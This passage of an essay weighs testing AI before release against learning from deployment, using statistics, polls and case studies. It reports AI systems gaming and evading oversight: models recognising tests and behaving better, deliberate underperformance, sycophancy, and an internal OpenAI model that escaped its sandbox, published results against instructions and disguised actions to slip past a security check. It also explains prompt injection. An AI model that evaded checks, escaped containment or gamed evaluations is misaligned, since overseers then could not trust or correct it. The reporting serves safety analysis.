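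A developer might reply that monitoring the chatbot, and withdrawing it if necessary, is enough. This would help with conditions 2 and 3, and releasing it in steps would satisfy condition 5. But these measures do nothing to secure democratic approval, and very little for people who are affected by the chatbot without using it. The appliance company's customers can't opt out of its assistant if they don't know that it reads their letters. An employee may be able to avoid the assistant only by finding another job, which is one reason to assess workplaces separately, as *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* does with van de Poel's framework.

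A failed condition does not automatically rule out a release. Van de Poel says stronger moral reasons can override a condition, and that his framework is not a checklist. A technology can also remain experimental in some respects after experience has made it less so in others. His example is nuclear energy, which has a long operating record, but not one long enough to show whether waste will stay safe for 10,000 years. Similarly, people have used chatbots to draft letters for years but have much less experience with agents that pay bills.

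The first condition bears most directly on the order of research and deployment. If a laboratory test or a small trial would reveal a risk, van de Poel thinks the developer should run it before exposing the public. This rules out using customers as a substitute for testing, but still allows a developer to release a system with unanswered questions if the developer has used the other reasonable ways of answering them.

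### What campaigners have asked for

The best-known public demands to stop are stricter and narrower than these arguments. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose one if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audits, to ensure that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

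Read literally, this is a very demanding standard. A developer would have to be sure beyond reasonable doubt about a system's future behaviour, whereas a jury has to be that sure only about something one person did in the past. But the letter's footnote supports the phrase by citing an international principle that AI should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk", which is much easier to meet. A system with a small, well-understood risk might meet that principle but not the letter's standard read literally.

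The letter also says that it does not call for a pause on AI development in general, and the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) add that the pause does not cover the use of systems already on the market. Someone could therefore sign the letter and still support deploying existing chatbots while studying them. A year later the institute explained that it had called the systems experiments because their makers did not know what capabilities or risks the next generation would have. That is close to van de Poel's definition of an experimental technology, although the institute applied it to training, before the public had used the system.

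The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, goes further. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, defined as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there is a broad consensus among scientists that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. Hardin (2026) gives the full text in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*.

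The two conditions are roughly fitness and consent. Scientists would have to agree that developers could build the system safely, and the public would have to want it. Even a system that every expert considered safe would stay prohibited without public support. The statement sets no deadline and does not define how broad the consensus or how strong the support must be. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. In practice it would be a ban until both conditions were met, which could take a very long time.

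The prohibition covers development because some supporters think people would get only one try with such a system. It does not cover ordinary AI products. A preamble to the statement, reproduced in *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, says innovative AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity. The signatories of the scientists' letter of October 2026 want less drastic measures. According to Infostart, they want a body to set containment standards for the whole industry and make serious incidents public. They also want some advanced models kept off outside networks at first and under independent supervision.

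### Delaying release or delaying development

"Slow down" can mean holding back a finished model or not making the next one. The autumn 2026 opinion piece in Observer asks only for the first. Its author thinks investment and research should continue at full speed, but that developers should thoroughly evaluate each new model for safety, security and reliability before releasing it widely, and compares this with drug approval. OpenAI delayed a model in this way when it stopped a roll-out because of safety concerns, which prompted the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*.

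WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model act on human values and intentions). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants mandatory outside testing, and rules that block training or deployment when a model passes certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

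Whether it helps more to delay release or development depends on where the harm would come from. Delaying release protects customers from a faulty product, but the model still exists. In a podcast episode about slowing AI down, 80,000 Hours (2026) points out that hackers could steal such a model, or that a sufficiently capable one might try to escape. Staff may also be using it internally. Delaying development avoids those dangers for a while and gives researchers more time to study existing models. It does not help people who already depend on a bad product because, as 80,000 Hours notes, companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and everyone could keep using today's.

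### What the public wants

Most Americans want AI development to slow down and companies to meet safety standards, but far fewer want development to stop. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed this. According to 최 in *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*, the pollsters surveyed 1,202 American adults from 24 to 27 September 2026, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points.

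Respondents also chose which of four options came closest to their view of what American AI companies should do. According to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, 30% said companies should stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, and 47% said they should slow down for the same purpose. Another 14% wanted companies to continue at the present pace, and 5% wanted them to speed up. So about three-quarters wanted development to slow or stop so that safety evaluation could catch up.

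Other polls broadly agree. In an AP-NORC survey of American adults, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, and to no regulation by 78% to 8%. The institute campaigns on AI policy, but Quinnipiac's results are broadly consistent with its findings.

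The Future of Life Institute's own poll warrants more caution. Hardin reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and that 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because the other 95% may include people who had no opinion or wanted only light regulation.

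Most of these questions are about the pace of development, so the answers are weak evidence of whether people want research to come before deployment. Gallup asked about testing before release, and 72% said independent experts should conduct the safety tests. That is strong support for outside testing, but it doesn't show what people think a system should have to pass or how long they would wait for it.

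## What testing before release can and cannot find

Most Americans want independent experts to test AI systems before release, but the assurance those experts could give depends on what tests can find. The argument for deploying now starts from the premise that some failure modes appear only in use. A test might miss a failure for four reasons. The failure may be too rare to turn up, the test may differ from real use in a way that matters, or the harm may arise only among many users or over many months. The model may also recognise the test and behave better than it otherwise would. Better testing can help a lot with some of these problems and very little with others.

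### Rare failures

Suppose the appliance company runs n old letters through its assistant and finds no failures. If the assistant fails on a share p of letters, and the letters are independent of one another, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The company wants the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with what it saw. Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would have produced a clean result less than 5% of the time, so the highest rate left satisfies

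(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, after n trials without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 letters without a failure, that limit is 3 in 10,000, or less than one failure a year on average for a company that answers fifty letters a week.

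The same result is much less comforting for a popular chatbot. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed language models process billions of queries a day. If a hypothetical chatbot handled 1.2 billion conversations a week, a failure that happens once in a million conversations would happen about 1,200 times a week. Ten thousand tests would have about a 99% chance of missing it (0.999999 multiplied by itself 10,000 times is about 0.99), so the developer could honestly report a perfect score.

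More tests help, but slowly. The developer would need 3 million tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. To show that the failure happens less than once a week, it would need 3.6 billion, which is as many conversations as the chatbot has in three weeks of real use. Makers of self-driving cars have the same problem with the number of test miles they need. Whether this much testing is worth doing depends on how much harm the failure would do. Giving the wrong opening hours 1,200 times a week is a nuisance, but giving instructions for a weapon that often would be a catastrophe.

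The rule also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use and that somebody would notice a failure. If the company generated its 10,000 letters from 100 templates, it may have run closer to 100 independent trials, and the bound would be 3%.

Testers who try to break a system look where failures are likely, so they find rare ones much faster. But because this isn't a fair sample, the number they find doesn't show how often the system fails. Jones and colleagues point out that this kind of search can turn up failures too rare ever to happen in practice, and can miss common ones if testers look in the wrong place.

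### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

Developers can learn more from each test than whether the model passed or failed. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, measure how likely each query is to produce a given failure, which they call its elicitation probability. A model might refuse a dangerous request almost every time but answer it once in 100,000 tries, and an ordinary test would record only a refusal.

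Most of the danger comes from the worst queries, so the researchers study how the worst gets worse as the number of queries grows. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. They turn each probability p into a score, s = −log(−log p), and rely on a result from the statistics of extreme events. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a score tends to fall in a straight line:

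log(1/n) = a × s(n) + b,

where s(n) is the score of Q(n). They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n.

Suppose, for example, that the worst query in 100 produces the failure once in 10⁶ tries, and the worst in 1,000 produces it once in 10⁵. The exponent has fallen by a sixth, from 6 to 5. On the straight line, it falls by another sixth with every tenfold increase in queries, to about 4.2 at 10,000 queries and about 3.5 at 100,000. The worst query in 100,000 should therefore produce the failure about once in 3,000 tries, although the developer has never seen such a query.

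To test the forecasting method, the researchers had a model write up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tried the queries on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the untuned versions of both, and mostly measured how likely a model was to produce one particular harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual result 86% of the time.

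Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, the figure was 72%, and the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average. The forecasts that missed must have been very far off, although most of the probabilities involved were tiny. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from average queries.

The paper also reports a smaller and more realistic trial on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which counted a query as successful if the answer contained a key piece of the instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model different job descriptions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts were off by about 5 percentage points on average, but a model's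 answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it would do.

Small probabilities can add up across many queries even if no single query is dangerous. If 500,000 people each send a query with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance that at least one of them gets a harmful answer is over 99%. A developer who checks only whether any query reliably produces a harmful answer would miss this risk.

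Better testing can remove much of the problem of rare failures, as long as somebody has named the failure in advance and the test queries resemble the real ones. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when test queries differ from real ones. Their forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many queries as their tests, because checking a forecast about billions of queries would have cost too much. They also assumed that attackers don't change tactics after a refusal, although real attackers do.

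### Conditions that differ from real ones

A large test can still miss a common failure if its conditions are wrong, and small differences in those conditions can matter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model, difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious action against simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using it. A tester who had tried only the more explicit wording would have put the rate at 0.4% instead of 12%.

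Test results also depend on whether the tester runs the model alone or the finished product. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, on office tasks designed to elicit actions such as unauthorised payments and data leaks. Sol caused an unintended outcome in 18.8% of tests without the default instructions about asking users for confirmation, and in 8.0% with them. A company that removes those instructions should expect a rate closer to 18.8%.

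Attackers can also try more than once. In OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt injections hidden in other material. The security firm Gray Swan used different attacks, allowed 15 attempts at each scenario, and estimated that attackers would succeed 8.5% of the time. If OpenAI's attacks had been independent, at least one of 15 attempts would have succeeded about 3% of the time, so repetition explains some of the gap and the choice of attacks presumably explains the rest.

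Tests may understate what a model can do. AISI found that standard tests cap how much computing power an agent may use, and that raising the cap changes its measured capability. A determined user may be willing to use more computing power than the tester did.

Developers can correct any of these differences once they know about them, but a harder problem is that they also choose the tests. OpenAI acknowledges that developers usually build traditional tests with specific failures in mind, which biases the tests towards situations that have already come up. After a long-running model failed in ways its tests had not covered, OpenAI concluded in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that test conditions will never perfectly match real ones. It is hard to see how this could be false for a system that accepts any request, even though the conclusion suits a company that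 wants to keep deploying.

Safety is also a reason to keep tests of agents unrealistic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues observe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict. For example, a test of whether an agent empties bank accounts should not use a real account with someone's savings in it. Testers can use a copy instead, but they have to make it convincing.

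### Effects among many users or over long periods

Some harms arise only across many conversations. If one shop's assistant misreads a new kind of invoice, the damage is small, but if a thousand shops use the same model, they may all misread it on the same morning. A fraudster who finds one trick that works can also use it on all of them. A tester who examines replies one at a time could grade every reply correctly and still miss these risks.

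A laboratory can study some interactions between agents before release, once it has thought of them. OpenAI built a test in which an agent doing a browsing task could find a simulated message board where other agents had apparently left improper instructions, such as to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and followed them in none. But OpenAI also says it noticed agents working for the same user communicating with one another inside its coding product, and that none of the tests it describes measure this.

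Harm to a person may also build up slowly. OpenAI now tests for emotional reliance on a chatbot by simulating extended conversations with artificial users, which is an improvement on grading single replies. However, an artificial user can only describe effects such as losing touch with friends, not experience them. OpenAI also uses AI judges to find past conversations in which the user's mood got worse and assess whether the model caused it. This may find subtler problems, but it requires conversations with real people.

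Even a model's ordinary failure rate can change while it is deployed. Williams and colleagues tracked misbehaviour in successive versions of ChatGPT and found that, for the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than it changed when the next model replaced it. OpenAI was changing the chatbot's instructions during these periods, so the drift may have several causes. Whatever the cause, a rate measured just before release may be out of date within months.

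Testing before release can find slow effects on individuals if the developer waits long enough. If an effect takes six months to develop, a developer could follow 500 volunteers for six months before releasing anything. Effects on a whole market or profession are much harder to reproduce, because 500 volunteers can't show what happens when most of a country's job applicants and most of its employers use the same assistant. Simulations may suggest what to look for, but it seems that no amount of testing before release could find some of these failures.

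### Models that recognise a test

Test awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model with this ability may behave better during a test than it otherwise would, so good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

Apollo Research, an outside organisation, tested Astra for deception and sabotage before its release. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra's written reasoning included a statement that it was being tested in 41.1% of samples at a very high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. The rate for the earlier GPT-5.5 was 27.7% at the very high setting. Apollo had only three days, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned.

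The 80,000 Hours podcast describes this as the testers telling OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe. This slightly overstates what the system card reports, since Apollo's assessment covered its own six test environments and not everything known about the model. But the podcast is right that a rule requiring developers to pass a safety test before continuing is no more reliable than the test.

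Other companies' models have the same problem. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its assessments, records that in May 2026 Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of test awareness Apollo had seen. Apollo also found evidence that an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had deliberately underperformed.

These percentages can mislead unless one separates what a model can do from what it tends to do. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, where they examine whether four models tell tests from real use. Williams and colleagues measured both ability and tendency for GPT-5.2. To measure ability, they gave a separate copy of the model a full transcript and asked whether it came from a test. To measure tendency, they checked whether the original model had raised that possibility unprompted in its reasoning, and whether it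 had considered how someone would grade or monitor it.

| Source of the transcript | Copy of the model called it a test | Reasoning mentioned a test of alignment | Reasoning considered grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Real conversations replayed with GPT-5.2 | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |

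GPT-5.2 could nearly always identify a traditional test when asked, but it mentioned being tested much less often when it wasn't asked. The clues were often simple, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py.

Recognising a test changes how a model behaves. Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that covert harmful behaviour rose when researchers removed a model's awareness of being in a test and fell when they added it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) say in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

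Testing can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In the hacking exercises, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. The test would overstate the danger if Astra attacked outside targets only when it had correctly identified them as fake. AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected the results, but it notes that other companies' models have wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before doing something they shouldn't.

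Counting how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning probably misses some cases where it recognises one. OpenAI found that merely telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning could make it write disproportionately less, so a model may recognise a test without writing so. A model may also mention a test and then behave as it would have anyway.

Testers can make their tests more realistic, and they should at least remove giveaways such as requests for solution.py. This probably won't solve the problem for good, because more capable models will get better at spotting the remaining signs of a test. When AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in an isolated test environment in 2026, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators, despite the institute's initial countermeasures. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy overview, recommends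 keeping models' reasoning readable and giving outside testers meaningful access. It also recommends stronger safeguards after release, which implies that tests alone are unlikely to be enough.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make a test resemble real use by building it from records of real use. OpenAI already keeps collections of difficult ChatGPT conversations in which earlier models responded badly, and runs new models on them. These collections are useful for checking whether a known weakness has improved. But because OpenAI chose the conversations for their difficulty, they don't show how often a model will fail with ordinary users.

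Williams and colleagues at OpenAI instead take a random sample of conversations between users and the current model. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader checks the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers search separately for new ones. After release, they run the same checks on real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

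The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. The conversations came from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, with identifying details removed. The researchers excluded business accounts, coding sessions and conversations with attached files. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

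When a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 comparable cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the collections of difficult conversations. Across three models, the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

The method did less well against the assumption that rates would not change. For GPT-5.4, its predictions were closer to the actual rate than the previous rate was in only 11 of 20 categories, and they were no better overall. They were closer in 8 of the 11 categories that changed substantially. Developers most want to know about those categories, but they don't know before release which ones they will be.

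The worst prediction was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted it in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Calculator hacking is also the method's best success. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the search for new misbehaviour would have found it before that model's release if OpenAI had been using the method then.

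Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product, not from changes in what users asked. The researchers estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold without those differences. OpenAI says it has since fixed what it suspects was the main cause. That is encouraging, but the estimate comes from the company that built the method, and the next forecast will be a better check on the method than this explanation of past errors.

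Agents are harder to replay, because each step may depend on files and websites that have since changed. OpenAI therefore has another model imitate the responses that the agent's tools would have given. In a trial on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff, a judge had to tell real sessions from imitated ones. The judge chose wrongly 11.6% of the time at first. This rose to 49.5% once the imitating model had the original session, the code and records of earlier tool responses, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

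OpenAI then used the technique on Astra before its release. Over 54,218 internal tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. However, the judge mistook the imitation for the real session only 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI excluded the cases in which either model expressed suspicion of a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is reasonable evidence of an improvement, though the exclusion can't remove cases in which a model suspected a test without writing it down.

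The rule of three still applies when testers replay old conversations. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a replay of 1 million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, and the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues could in principle be used on the same data. Neither would help with requests that people make only because a new model can do something the old one couldn't, since those requests aren't in the old conversations.

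### Where the conversations come from

A developer can replay conversations only if somebody has already had them. Supporters of deploying now can therefore argue, with good reason, that the best test of the next model uses data from the deployment of the last one. This also weakens the claim that testing could have replaced deployment all along, since a laboratory that had never released a model would have had no conversations to replay.

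But the data need not come from a public release. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for explicitly agreeing to share what they wrote. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT data. They correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time. These results are surprisingly good for conversations up to three years old, and they show that outside researchers can make rough forecasts without a company's private records.

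Developers could get better data by recruiting consenting users for testing. Jones and colleagues also suggest small trials as a source of realistic queries. Such a pilot would meet van de Poel's demand that developers use other reasonable ways of learning before they expose the public, and its participants would know they were in an experiment. A pilot still involves use, so it doesn't refute the premise that some failures appear only in use, but it does show that developers can learn from use without releasing a product to everyone.

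Pilots can miss failures too. OpenAI expected that people who volunteer to share their chats would not represent more sensitive uses, and someone going through a divorce or a psychotic episode is unlikely to sign up. Pilots are also small. If the appliance company recruited 1,000 customers who wrote five letters each, seeing no failures would put an upper bound of 6 in 10,000 on the failure rate. Few fraudsters would volunteer, so the company would have to pay people to imitate them, and would again rely on guesses about what fraudsters might try.

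## What has been learned from systems in use

The argument for deploying AI systems and studying them at the same time assumes that deployers notice failures and act on them. OpenAI has published accounts of three relevant cases, from 2022, 2025 and 2026. Useful questions about each case are what failed, who noticed, whether testing could have caught the problem, what changed afterwards and what harm occurred before that change. Companies choose which of their failures to write about, so these cases can show that a deployer sometimes learns from use, but not how often.

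### Misuse of GPT-3 and Codex

In June 2020 OpenAI began letting outside developers build products on GPT-3, and it later did the same with Codex, a model that writes code. OpenAI had studied propaganda for years, and its first rules and detection systems focused on dangers that research had suggested, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malicious software from Codex.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had detected and stopped hundreds of actors misusing GPT-3. Many were using it in ways OpenAI had either not anticipated or not expected to be so common, such as promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI could detect this misuse because it ran GPT-3 on its own computers. With GPT-2, which it had published, it could only watch public forums for people planning misuse.

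Testing could have caught only part of this. A tester can easily find out whether GPT-3 will write an advertisement for a useless pill, but not how many people will ask it to.

Some lessons came from small pilots rather than releases to the general public. OpenAI had limited the length of GPT-3's output because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study of longer texts showed that the limits had little effect on how often people broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading material might be the greater risk.

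OpenAI then revised its policies and built software to recognise content such as hate speech and violence. It also developed its own measures of toxic output, because academic tests often didn't resemble real requests. Some used multiple-choice questions, for example, while customers wanted the model to write. OpenAI used the new software and measures to improve the training data for its models. This is modest evidence that lessons from one model can help with the next.

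OpenAI gives no estimate of how much spam its customers sent before it stopped them, and the "hundreds" are only the ones it caught. It admits that it was slower to deal with misuse where it had no clear policy, and that it could have filtered toxic training data more aggressively but had first thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project, not a product. It could have corrected the filtering before any customer used the model.

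Miles Brundage, who later accused OpenAI of misrepresenting the GPT-2 release, co-wrote the 2022 account. He and his colleagues acknowledged that some models benefit more than others from study before deployment, and they didn't claim that every developer should copy OpenAI.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and the chatbot became noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or praise its users even when they were wrong or about to do something harmful. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

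OpenAI finished rolling out an update to its chatbot on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could tell from users' complaints and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the chatbot's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. So a company that hosts its own model can notice a bad update and reverse it within days.

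OpenAI released the update even though some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company's automated tests of behaviour had generally looked good. It had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other people's, and those users seemed to like it.

OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but no test in the launch process measured it. Researchers at the company were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but the launch process did not yet include their work. OpenAI therefore had to choose between its testers' unease and good quantitative results. It relied on the quantitative results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

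OpenAI's release of a sycophantic model is weak evidence that some failures appear only in use, since a few people who talked to the model before release had half-noticed the problem. A test for sycophancy would probably have confirmed it. The small trial with real users made things worse, because OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery. Data from real use can mislead a developer when the failure makes users happy.

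OpenAI had made much the same mistake in training. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, attributes the problem to the company's focus on short-term feedback. The longer account adds that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem in combination. This fits Robert Trager's point that developers learn less from a release when they change many things at once. OpenAI could offer only an early assessment of the cause.

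After releasing a sycophantic chatbot update, OpenAI promised to treat personality and other behaviour as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an optional early trial for some updates. It had not announced the sycophantic update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it said it would announce even small changes from then on. These reforms are sensible, but a company could have adopted nearly all of them without first releasing such an update.

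Neither account estimates how many people the update harmed. OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If 200 million of them used the new version before OpenAI withdrew it, and one in 10,000 of those asked it whether to stop taking a medicine or leave a partner, then 20,000 people would have consulted a chatbot that was too inclined to agree with them.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article about the episode, relays a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT to celebrate going hungry, which it did. Someone who really had the disorder could have sent the same message and might never have reported the reply as a fault.

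### A long-running model inside OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI described failures of a model it had deployed only internally, to a limited group whose use it monitored. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and the model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a technical restriction, but this one often kept trying until it found a way around the restriction.

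In one case the model escaped its restricted environment and published its results on a public website, although its user had told it to share them only inside the company. In another, a security check blocked the model, which then disguised its actions so that the check no longer recognised them. OpenAI's existing controls mostly judged one action at a time, so they could miss a series of acceptable-looking steps that led to something nobody would have approved.

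OpenAI says its tests had not captured this behaviour, and presents the case as support for iterative deployment. That support is weaker than it first appears, because both incidents arose in work that closely resembled a test. In one, the model published its results during an internal evaluation of its ability to train a small language model quickly. In the other, the security check blocked it while it was trying to recover other systems' solutions to its assigned problem from an evaluation server. OpenAI might have caught the behaviour before internal deployment if its safety tests had run for as long as these tasks and someone had examined the whole session. But it may not have known it needed such tests until it saw the model at work.

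OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, so it trained them to remember better. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole session, pauses it if the model seems to be bypassing a restriction, and asks the user to check. The company reports that improving on the new tests also led to safer behaviour in real use. Anthropic has since adopted a similar practice, and its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions alignment tests modelled on real incidents.

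Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. But the model may not misbehave again in a replay, because its behaviour is partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. This makes it hard to know how much a small set of replays shows.

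Some readers may also disagree with OpenAI about which misses are minor. In one of its examples, the model tried and failed, for no good reason, to get into other employees' computing environments. In another, it issued a command that would have shut down every program it had permission to stop on one machine, but the command timed out.

All this evidence comes from OpenAI, the model's developer. The company said it had observed no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access, but that record covers limited use of one model. In the same month, OpenAI agents under evaluation attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

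The internal deployment caused little known harm. OpenAI quickly withdrew the published results, but others had already seen them, and six successive record-breaking entries in a public competition cited them. One of those entries came from a rival company's model, which credited OpenAI's model. The harm would have been much worse if the model had published customers' data.

### Prompt injection, a flaw known at release

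OpenAI discovered or took seriously each of those failures only after it had begun using the model. By contrast, developers already know about prompt injection when they release a product, and they release it anyway because nobody has a complete fix.

The flaw arises because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any document it has to work on as one stream of text. The developer may mean the first paragraph as instructions and the rest as material to work on, but the model has no separate channel for instructions, so it may follow one that appears in a customer's letter.

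In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* because he had noticed experienced security professionals treating the two problems as alike. In SQL injection, the older problem, a database wrongly runs text from a website visitor as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text, whatever it contains.

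Developers can eliminate SQL injection, but language models have no equivalent fix for prompt injection. They can train a model to prioritize their instructions, mark which text is untrusted, or scan documents for suspicious passages. David C thinks these methods make attacks harder, but each tries to impose a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology doesn't make. A filter that blocks known phrases is especially weak, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. David C therefore thinks developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection, and he warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" it.

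The history of SQL injection shows that learning from use can be slow and harmful. People first described the attack in the 1990s, and by the time it peaked around 2010, many websites depended on SQL databases and few had protected them. Safer defaults became normal only after a decade of break-ins and leaks. David C fears the same pattern with AI, and this time developers have no known fix to adopt.

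OpenAI makes Atlas, a web browser that ChatGPT can operate for the user. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company had been working on defences long before it launched Atlas.

After launching Atlas, OpenAI kept looking for new attacks on its browser agent by using an AI attacker. The attacker proposes an attack, tests it on a simulated copy of the agent, and improves it before making a final attempt. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the attacks that worked. This internal testing revealed a new class of attack before OpenAI had seen it in real attacks, and the company updated Atlas in response. OpenAI says it can also use attacks on real users in the same process.

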